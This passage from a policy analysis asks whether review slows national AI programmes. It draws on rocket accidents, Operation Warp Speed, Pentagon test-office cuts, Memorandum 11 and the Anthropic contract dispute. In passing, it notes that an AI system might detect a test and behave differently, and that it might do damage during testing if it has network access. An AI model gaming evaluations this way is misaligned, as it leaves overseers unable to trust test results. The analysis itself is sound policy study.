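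Levin and Maas call the first condition a "runway", a period in which researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a huge engineering project could finish the job within a few years. They cite the Strategic Computing Initiative as a premature attempt. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would require. Levin and Maas add that a runway might never appear, because one last discovery could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI, leaving a crash programme with little to speed up.

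In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, and proposed six signs that it was getting close. Some of these signs have since become much stronger. One is a formula that relates resources to results. AI developers can use scaling laws to predict how a model's errors fall with more computing power and data, but not when a model will be able to run a laboratory. Another sign is that progress depends more on capital than on rare talent, and Chessen and Martell thought that a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027. A third is the behaviour of people with inside knowledge. No AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year when Levin and Maas wrote, which they took as evidence against a runway, but this is no longer true.

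Another of their signs is quick feedback, and how quickly it comes depends on the task. A computer can check a program or a proof in minutes, but a biology experiment may take months, as may testing whether a system behaves well over long periods of use. They also looked for several independent routes around each obstacle. The leading companies use similar methods, so their attempts might all fail for the same reason. Scherer's ten parallel attempts were likely to produce a success only because they were independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, ten would be no better than one. This is a good argument for Chessen and Martell's proposal that the government pay for technical approaches that companies neglect.

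The remaining sign that a crash programme could save time is a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Developers have something like such a list for making models more capable, but much less of one for alignment, where researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. Extra money would therefore speed up work on capability more than work on alignment. At Hanford, by contrast, the engineers who rushed to build the reactor could calculate how much more fuel would keep it running.

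If AI has reached the stage where a crash programme could speed it up, private companies are already racing to develop it. Levin and Maas imagined a project too large for the private sector, so that only a state could bring the date forward. A government that joins now can add less than that, but it could still pool the companies' resources. Suppose three companies each hold a third of the chips, and the computing power used in the largest training run grows fourfold every year. Combining their chips would triple the largest run, which is worth about nine and a half months of growth. But the project would get that gain only once, and it would merge three teams that might have tried different approaches.

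An AGI project also has no obvious end point. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had clear tests of success, a nuclear explosion and a Moon landing, but officials could argue for years about whether an AI system is as good as people at everything. A project could choose a narrower target, such as a system that can do all of an AI researcher's job. Success would be easier to recognise, but it might lead to rapid self-improvement before anyone was ready.

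Chessen and Martell think the Manhattan Project is a bad model for AGI because it served a single use, which also made it manageable. AGI would be a general-purpose technology, and they argue, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that national power depends on how widely a country applies such a technology. If they are right, a crash programme would speed up the first working system, which matters less than the years of adoption afterwards. However, the Apollo-style programme they propose instead would differ from the real Apollo, which trained students and produced useful spin-offs while working towards one landing for one agency. A programme for schools, hospitals, power plants and cyber defence would have Apollo's budget without the single goal that let Apollo's managers settle arguments.

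### The Genesis Mission after a year

The government's largest AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, already has that breadth. President Trump signed the order creating it on 24 November 2025, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (2025), delivered to the House science committee. Officials compared it with the Manhattan Project, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), from Hill Heat, a website hostile to the administration, traces the mission's modest first funding to $150 million in that year's budget law for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies.

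By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission and committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. In October the department announced another $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

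Congress was less forthcoming about 2027.

| Source of support | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, by July 2026 | over $5 billion | Awards, funding calls, data and facilities |
| Companies, by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
| President's request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | The Energy Department's new AI and quantum office |
| House bill for 2027 | nothing | The same office |
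| Senate committee draft for 2027 | up to about $468 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices |

The House Appropriations Committee included support for the mission in an $8.525 billion budget for the department's existing Office of Science. AGU (2026), the American society of earth and space scientists, reported that the committee wanted more detail on costs and infrastructure. In late November Congress still had not passed a budget for 2027, and the department was running on stopgap funding at 2026 levels, due to expire on 11 December.

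*An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (House Science Committee, 2026) shows that the administration wanted to move much of the $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen by $1.11 billion. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its funding. The total for all the department's science offices would have risen by only $116 million. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the mission's director, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, but the 2027 request did propose a transfer. A crash programme gets first call on resources, and here Congress was protecting the other programmes that needed them.

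A programme on Apollo's scale would now cost $100 billion a year. The Senate draft would provide less than half of 1% of that, and even the agencies' $5 billion, which includes data and facilities as well as cash, is about 5% of one year's cost. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". More money would fund more projects, but it is less clear what it would finish sooner, because the White House lists 18 challenges, from childhood cancer and the power grid to tracing nuclear debris, alongside a general aim of doubling the country's research output.

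Leadership is spread out too. Babin said the Energy Department led the mission, and seven months later the White House said that it did. Gil directs the mission, but other agencies control their own contributions, so he has far less authority over them than Groves had. Money would also be slow to clear some of his bottlenecks, such as converting decades of scientific records into a form that AI systems can use.

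Genesis can be a good programme without being a crash programme. Gil calls it a "decade-long endeavor", and a broad portfolio of research with competitive awards is a normal way to support science. Parts of it could become crash programmes if the government wanted a particular result badly enough. One of its listed challenges is to build the first fault-tolerant quantum computer useful to scientists. It would be clear when that goal had been met, but physicists may not yet know enough about how to build one for more funding to ensure it is finished by a chosen date.

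## Technical review in hurried programmes

The fourth premise of the argument from urgency is that review takes time that could decide the race. Testing this premise requires knowing how long particular checks would have taken and what happened when a programme went ahead without them. Four failures in the Soviet and American rocket programmes offer some evidence on both.

### Four failures

In the autumn of 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first flight of a new ICBM, the R-16. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, work was ahead of schedule for a July 1961 launch when Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, moved the date up to 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

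Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Everyone without a job to do should then have left the pad, but about 150 people stayed, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. One was Nedelin, and the officers who should have enforced the rule were his subordinates. That day an electrical fault burst the wrong seals, and the missile could then stay fuelled for no more than two days. The head of the test range later said his team had proposed draining it, without success. Nobody had written a procedure for draining an R-16, and draining this one would have made it useless for another attempt, so technicians repaired it with its tanks full.

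On the evening of 24 October, with about 250 people nearby, the launch team reset a switch that it should have reset before powering up the missile. The second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below it. Soviet records indicate that 92 people died, including Nedelin, but a 1994 commission counted 78.

In their main conclusions, the Soviet investigators blamed a flaw in the control system and overconfident managers, rather than the deadline. The evidence of pressure is the change of date and witnesses' memories of at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, suspect a deeper flaw in safety management, which they trace to cultural and political values. The electrical fault might also have occurred on a relaxed schedule, but it would have killed few people, if any,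 had the pad been nearly empty.

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal in the Apollo 1 capsule. The capsule contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The organisations running the test had not classed it as hazardous, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (Apollo 204 was the mission's official number). *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, explains that the launch centre therefore had not applied its usual procedures for dangerous tests, and no fire or medical teams were standing by.

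There were signs of hurry. NASA and the contractor went ahead on an oral agreement, without signing the list of things to settle before the test. The contractor had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding. But the board did not name schedule pressure as a cause, and some of the causes had little to do with haste. Earlier American capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire, which hid the danger, according to *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020). In 1966 a test rig for Apollo's life-support system did catch fire in pure oxygen, but the report was classified, so many of the people who needed it couldn't read it.

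More precautions at the pad might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew. Pressure from the fire held the inner hatch shut, and the men lost consciousness quickly. To be useful, a review would have had to lead to changes in the capsule itself, such as removing flammable material or fitting a better hatch.

Three months later the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov. All three uncrewed test flights had failed, and engineers had identified more than 100 critical problems. Both parachutes failed on the way down, and Komarov died. Barth and colleagues trace the failure to the parachute container, which was damaged while workers baked on the heat protection. Nobody was required to inspect it afterwards. A second craft had the same fault, and its three cosmonauts would very likely have died too if they had taken off as planned.

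Pressure explains the decision to fly well, since Soviet leaders wanted to regain the lead in space and mark the revolution's 50th anniversary. It explains the missing inspection less well, because a slower programme might also have overlooked it. However, another uncrewed flight of a craft built the same way would probably have exposed the fault without killing anyone.

The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never fired the whole stage on the ground. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, overruled Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing, and decided that a big enough test stand would take too much time and money. The engineers could not test every engine before flight, because each could fire only once. They fired two from each batch of six and, if those worked, installed the other four.

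All four launches failed while the first stage was still burning. On the second, in July 1969, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. No deaths were reported. Ground firing would probably have revealed the engine and plumbing faults behind three of the failures. The third flight ended in an uncontrolled roll caused by the way the exhaust jets interacted in the air, which ground firing might not have revealed. Haste is a clearer cause here than in the Apollo fire, though lack of money was also a reason for doing without a test stand.

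| Failure | Missing check | Time it might have taken | Delay after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Draining the missile and clearing the pad before repairs | Weeks | About 3 months to the next launch |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Fire-safety review of the ground test | Weeks, or months with a new hatch | Just over 20 months to the first crewed flight |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | A successful uncrewed flight | About 6 months | 18 months to the next crewed flight |
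| N1, 1969–72 | Firing the whole first stage on the ground | A year or more | No successful flight before cancellation in 1974 |

The times in the third column are rough guesses, although the Soviets did need six months after Komarov's death to fly a Soyuz successfully without a crew. By these estimates, skipping the check lost more time than it saved in all four cases. But even with the delay, the R-16 flew in February 1961, five months before the original target. Someone who cared only about the date could call Nedelin's haste a success, so the objection to it has to rest on the deaths.

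The Apollo figure of 20 months probably far overstates the delay to the Moon landing, because the lunar lander was not ready for its first uncrewed flight until January 1968.

### Accidents as evidence

People remember accidents better than hurried work that went well. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December on a Saturn V, although the rocket's previous flight had malfunctioned badly. The crew came home safely, but if they had died, historians would probably cite the decision as a classic case of recklessness.

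Barth and colleagues examined eight mishaps from the early days of crewed spacecraft and found poor schedule control in five, mostly overoptimistic timetables. Showing whether tight schedules raise the risk also requires knowing how common they are in uneventful operations, which nobody seems to have counted. If five in eight uneventful operations also had tight schedules, the schedules would make no difference. If only one in five did, an operation with a tight schedule would be nearly seven times as likely to end in a mishap as one without. The study also found inadequate inspection in six of the eight mishaps and weak technical controls in all of them, and those problems can occur at any pace.

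Unhurried programmes fail too. In 1980 an explosion at the Plesetsk launch site killed 48 people who were fuelling a Soviet rocket of a type that had flown for 16 years with one failure in flight. The American Space Shuttle was years behind schedule in March 1981, when technicians entered a compartment full of nitrogen after a countdown rehearsal and three of them died. Work that day was nonetheless rushed, and managers had authorised more than 500 departures from standard procedure so that other jobs could continue during the rehearsal.

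### Rickover's naval reactors

Evidence from fast programmes that kept their checks is harder to dismiss as hindsight. Rickover's nuclear submarine programme, for example, began building the *Nautilus* while work on its prototype reactor was still under way, but Rickover didn't cut the prototype's tests short. In June 1953, after 24 hours at full power, the engineers had the data they wanted. Rickover told them to keep going for about four days, until the reactor had produced enough power to take a submarine across the Atlantic.

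In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during dockside tests of the *Nautilus*. The shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover ordered the yard to replace all the suspect pipe. The submarine went to sea under nuclear power four months later.

The US Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet Union, by contrast, rushed the submarine K-19 into service without a backup cooling system for its reactors, and a coolant leak in July 1961 killed eight of its crew within weeks.

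The American submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, is a closer comparison. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 pipe joints outside the reactor plant with ultrasound and found about 14% of them below standard. It then stopped testing because continuing would have delayed the submarine. Naval investigators thought a burst pipe was the most likely cause, though nobody could prove it.

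Rickover's success is evidence against the view that review must be independent. Outside experts advised the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety, but Rickover both ran the programme and enforced most of its standards. Nedelin had a similar double role as chairman of the commission overseeing the R-16 tests. One difference may be that Rickover expected to answer for his reactors for decades, and kept his job until 1982, while Nedelin was working towards a date two weeks away. A government cannot count on finding another Rickover, so it has a practical reason to give someone outside the programme the power to stop a test.

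### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up work on COVID-19 vaccines. Its goal was 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021, and by the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). It supported the parallel development of six vaccines that used three different methods, and it also overlapped steps in development, as with Moderna's vaccine.

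| Step | Began | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Small human trial (phase 1) | 16 March 2020 | Data from earlier vaccines made the same way; animal studies continued alongside |
| Medium-sized trial (phase 2) | 29 May | Early phase 1 results |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Summer | No proof that the vaccine worked; the government accepted the risk of waste |
| Final trial of about 30,000 people (phase 3) | 27 July | Early safety and antibody results, but not the end of phases 1 and 2 |
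| Regulator's authorisation | 18 December | Phase 3 results, with about two months of follow-up |
| Public vaccination | 21 December | Authorisation |

The programme shortened some checks as well as overlapping them. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing data before its phase 3 trial, when it might normally have spent six months. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepted a median of two months of safety follow-up, although a full licence normally requires at least six. It chose two months because most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination.

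Keeping the final trials delayed vaccination while people were dying. Between 27 July and the first public vaccinations on 14 December, about 150,000 Americans died of COVID-19. Earlier authorisation could have saved only some of them, because few doses were available. By the end of January 2021 companies had released about 64 million doses and were short of factories, materials and trained staff. Manufacturing limited the supply at least as much as review did.

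Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before testing it in a large trial. The trial's investigators later reported that it worked well, though some outside scientists questioned their data. Russia may have been right about the vaccine, but it could easily have been wrong. The German company CureVac used the same mRNA method as the two vaccines the FDA authorised in December 2020, but its final trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only about 48%. The European Union had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses. Without the trial, governments might have given people a much weaker vaccine and taken months to notice.

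### Overlapping steps and removing checks

Overlapping steps mainly risks wasting money, while removing checks risks harming users. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a three-month test has a 90% chance of catching it. If the maker starts production during the test, it has an 18% chance of having to scrap or rework the product, but the chance that a flawed product reaches users is only 2%. If the maker skips the test, that chance is 20%. Both choices get the product out three months sooner than testing before production, provided the test finds nothing wrong and production takes at least three months.

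This holds only if nobody is exposed to the product before the test is over. At the R-16 pad, workers repaired the missile while it was fuelled, and in the Shuttle accident other jobs continued during a hazardous operation, which put people in danger in both cases. Warp Speed also exposed people early, but they were volunteers, and companies collected safety data from a small group before enrolling tens of thousands.

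Overlap can also weaken a check that remains in place. Once a government has paid for a large stock of vaccine, its officials have a reason to want good results. The FDA, which had not made the doses and did not have to justify buying them, decided whether to authorise Warp Speed's vaccines. In the autumn of 2020 its guidance called for two months of follow-up, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance, but the FDA published the requirement anyway.

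### How far this carries over to AI

Much of the work around an AI system can overlap with testing at little risk. A government can build data centres, train staff, prepare records and negotiate contracts while evaluators are still examining a model. If the model fails, the government loses some of the money it spent, but most of the facilities will suit another model. This weakens the fourth premise, because a month of testing does not have to delay everything else by a month.

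Vaccine regulators also had a test that most experts accepted. In June 2020, before the large trials began, the FDA said that a vaccine should reduce disease by at least half. General-purpose AI systems have no equivalent test, because nobody can list all the ways people will use them, and experts disagree about which results would show that they were safe. Supporters of speed can fairly say that a government shouldn't wait for a test that doesn't exist. Their critics can fairly reply that the lack of a test is a reason to keep the system away from dangerous uses. A government can accommodate both points by fielding the system quickly for low-stakes work only.

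Regulators could borrow the idea of phases by giving a system to a few users for minor tasks and widening its use as results come in. This works well for finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million uses a day, that would mean up to 300 serious failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if an enemy is trying to deceive the system, or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently.

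It is also harder to say when exposure to an AI system begins. A vaccine in a warehouse can't hurt anyone, but a very capable AI system might do damage during training or testing if it had access to other computers. Developers may also use a model to write code and run experiments long before they release it. For such systems, overlapping development with safety testing could risk harm as well as money, and some checks would have to come before the next stage of training rather than before release.

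The companies in Operation Warp Speed saved time by relying on safety data from earlier vaccines made by the same method, and the FDA allowed this where scientists understood the method well. AI developers have a similar reason to reuse safety test results from a previous model, especially if they release new versions every few months. But a new version may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't, and the old tests are least likely to cover those new abilities.

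## Testing and oversight of American military AI since 2025

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent weapons testers. Seven months later, he told the armed forces to become "AI-first". Cutting review makes sense for a country in a race if review is slow and catches little. The Pentagon's experience since the cuts offers some evidence on both points, although many of their effects may take years to appear.

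### What the test office can and cannot do

The testers belong to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of failed weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat with deadly results.

The armed services run most field trials themselves. For major weapons, DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the trials and analyses the results. The director then tells the defense secretary and Congress whether the trials were adequate and whether the weapon works in the hands of ordinary troops. By law, a major weapon can't normally go into full production before they receive that report.

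The director can't cancel anything, however, and a secretary who has read a damning report may buy the weapon anyway.

Many programmes fall outside the formal mandate of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). Military Times reports that the mandate excludes the "middle tier", the rapid route meant to take five years, so the office has to choose to add such programmes to its list. Because a commercial chatbot isn't a weapons programme, the department could probably give one to all three million of its staff without DOT&E testing it.

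### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025 cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the Pentagon's testing office. He said these functions made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly. He ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Its contractors had to stop work within seven days.

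Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. That is less than 0.03% of the $1.15 trillion that the House of Representatives later voted to authorise for defence in 2027, so the case for the cuts depends mainly on speed. In 2015, GAO found that DOT&E's oversight had caused few serious disputes and only limited cost increases and delays. The finding is old and concerned conventional weapons, but it is direct evidence of how much time the office's reviews take, and it does not support the fourth premise.

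Congress asked GAO to examine the reorganisation, and GAO published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June. The report's appendix lists the office's authorised civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
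| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times and Senator Warren's office (2026) give a higher starting figure of 126 posts, possibly because the appendix leaves out two divisions that the reorganisation abolished, one of which had handled emerging technologies. Depending on the figure used, the testing office initially lost 66% or 76% of its civilian posts, and it had recovered only some of them by January 2026.

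According to GAO, DOT&E's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. Some of the 92 removals were harmless, because the programme had finished its tests, merged with another or ended. In other cases DOT&E decided that the programme no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from two or three to nearly four.

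DOT&E covered even less of the middle tier. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes there, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically for more of this work. Its action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services might use the rapid route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. A service would be tempted to do so when a weapon is late or performing badly, which is also when an outside test is most useful.

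GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. But action officers told the auditors that they had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They had particular gaps in electronic warfare. The order was meant to speed things up, but it also caused a delay, because stopping work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it reported no confirmed case of a weapon reaching the field with a fault that the testers had missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office will find and record fewer faults. However, much of GAO's evidence came from the action officers, who had lost colleagues and naturally believed in the value of their work.

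The reorganisation also lowered the testers' rank. Hegseth abolished the office's senior deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. According to Senator Warren's office, GAO found that this standing had helped shape how important the services considered DOT&E in decisions about testing. Rank can affect safety, as it did when Nedelin's subordinates failed to clear the R-16 launch pad.

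### The case for changing how the Pentagon tests

In a speech in November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance of wasting money or buying the wrong thing, and operational risk is the chance that forces will fail in combat. This trade-off makes sense for concurrency, which mainly risks money, but less sense for cuts to operational testing, because a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk.

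A better argument for reform is that Congress designed DOT&E for aircraft and guns, which stay much the same for years. AI companies may replace a model within months, so the results of a year-long trial would describe a system nobody uses any more. The department could reasonably want shorter tests that staff can repeat on every new version. But designing them requires people who understand both testing and AI, and the reorganisation removed a division that worked on emerging technologies.

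GAO has also recommended ways to speed up testing without reducing it. The department could involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds, and make more use of digital twins, which are computer models of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. If testers help plan a programme from the start, they can collect much of their evidence while other work continues, as vaccine companies did in 2020.

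### Three people for responsible AI

DOT&E tests weapons of every kind. A smaller group, the Responsible AI Division, helps the department's many AI projects follow the department's own principles. The division is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved that office under the department's research chief to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

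On 14 October 2026 GAO published a study of this work. Military Times reports that the division was allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A working council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence.

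GAO also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles, which date from 2021 and encourage verification and continuous monitoring. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

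Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring would work. Still, monitoring is easier to design into a system than to add later, and it matters more when the department has shortened the tests. Hegseth argued for fielding AI early because users would find the faults quickly, but they can do that only if someone is looking for faults.

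Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. Project managers can therefore ignore them without breaking a binding rule, but they may have to explain a missed deadline to the secretary.

According to ExecutiveGov, GAO argues that responsible practices enable faster adoption. If so, the fourth premise is wrong for this kind of review. The argument is plausible, because a project that can borrow a tested method doesn't have to invent one, and users will adopt a tool sooner if they trust it. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that working together might have eased problems they had during the council's long break. But these opinions don't show that projects with better practices reached users sooner. GAO could test its claim by comparing delivery times.

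The division had three people and its council wasn't meeting, which makes the opposite claim, that responsible AI work was slowing the department down, even harder to believe. The department agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem, although its officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's restructuring. By 22 October it had done neither.

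### Memorandum 11

President Trump set a broader policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI and to get the most advanced models "without delay". He also required assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what its users need.

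The memorandum requires every AI system that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change, including in ways its designers did not intend. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and they can monitor what a controllable system does and correct it. Steerability is close to alignment, so Trump was demanding something that Hegseth's January strategy, on one reading, had told officials to worry about less.

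These properties are much easier to define than to measure. Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They could probably produce sensible tests of reliability in that time. Steerability is harder to test, because a model may detect the test and behave differently. The memorandum also calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range, but building one depends on money from Congress.

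Under President Biden, companies voluntarily submitted their most advanced models for testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. Memorandum 11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. These agencies can use classified data and simulate a realistic enemy, which civilian testers usually can't. But they also buy the systems, and the memorandum's public text does not require testers to be independent of the officials who want a system. DOT&E is independent of those officials, but it now has about half its former civilian posts, or fewer.

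In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz approach the memorandum differently. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), starts from the government's dependence on companies for models it can't build itself. He thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as both necessary, rather than as a trade-off. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the main safeguards into law.

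Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders answerable for how their forces use AI, which experts in both parties have long favoured, but he doubts whether the administration will carry out its policy, given its view of executive power. The privacy group EPIC is more hostile. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it regards the language on civil liberties as lip service.

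Testing is still necessary when commanders are accountable for AI systems, because they can judge whether to use a system only if someone has found out where it fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, commenting on GAO's October study, said that human control depends on understanding a system's limits through development, rigorous testing and training. Without that knowledge, a commander will take the blame for errors they could have done little to prevent.

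### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum's contract rules are partly a response to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, he moved to label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic sued, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

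The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide how the country fights. Officers also need to know that a company won't withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation because it objects to what they are doing. A supplier can reply that it may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer, and that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law barely covers a new technology.

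The fourth premise has little bearing on this dispute. Anthropic's limits would have ruled out two uses without making the Pentagon wait for a test or an approval. The department chose other vendors, which is an odd result if speed was the aim. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

In Memorandum 11, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if troops depend on it. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. They must also buy from several suppliers, so that no single company becomes indispensable.

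The ban on interference can delay safety fixes. If a company discovered that an enemy could trick one of its models into misidentifying targets, it could not withdraw or substantially change the model until an official agreed. Approval might take an hour if the agency has someone ready to deal with such reports, but it could take weeks if nobody is responsible for them. Nguyen thinks the ban settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not who decides what the government may lawfully do with it.

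### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. In Memorandum 11, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

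The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met it. In October Daniels still called "appropriate levels of human judgment" the department's own term, which is slight evidence that the wording hadn't changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, had argued in July for updating the existing definitions, when people disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. The definitions matter for testing because they determine which weapons get the senior reviews.

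In April the military had also changed a related document, approving new principles for choosing targets. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg journalists discovered. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document says that humans currently initiate actions, and it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems and that the military would need clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

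The document and the official's statement can both be accurate, because the document concerns the future and the statement concerns the present. If the military moves to monitoring, it will need more testing beforehand, because a person who has to start each action can refuse a bad one, while a person watching many fast actions may notice an error only after it has done harm.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

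On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The auditor could still be useful if the companies gave it full access and published its findings. The accord concerns how companies govern themselves, so it does not replace the Pentagon's checks on how troops use the companies' models.

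Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton chairs. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies among those the task force will consult. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump said the task force would ensure that America kept its lead.

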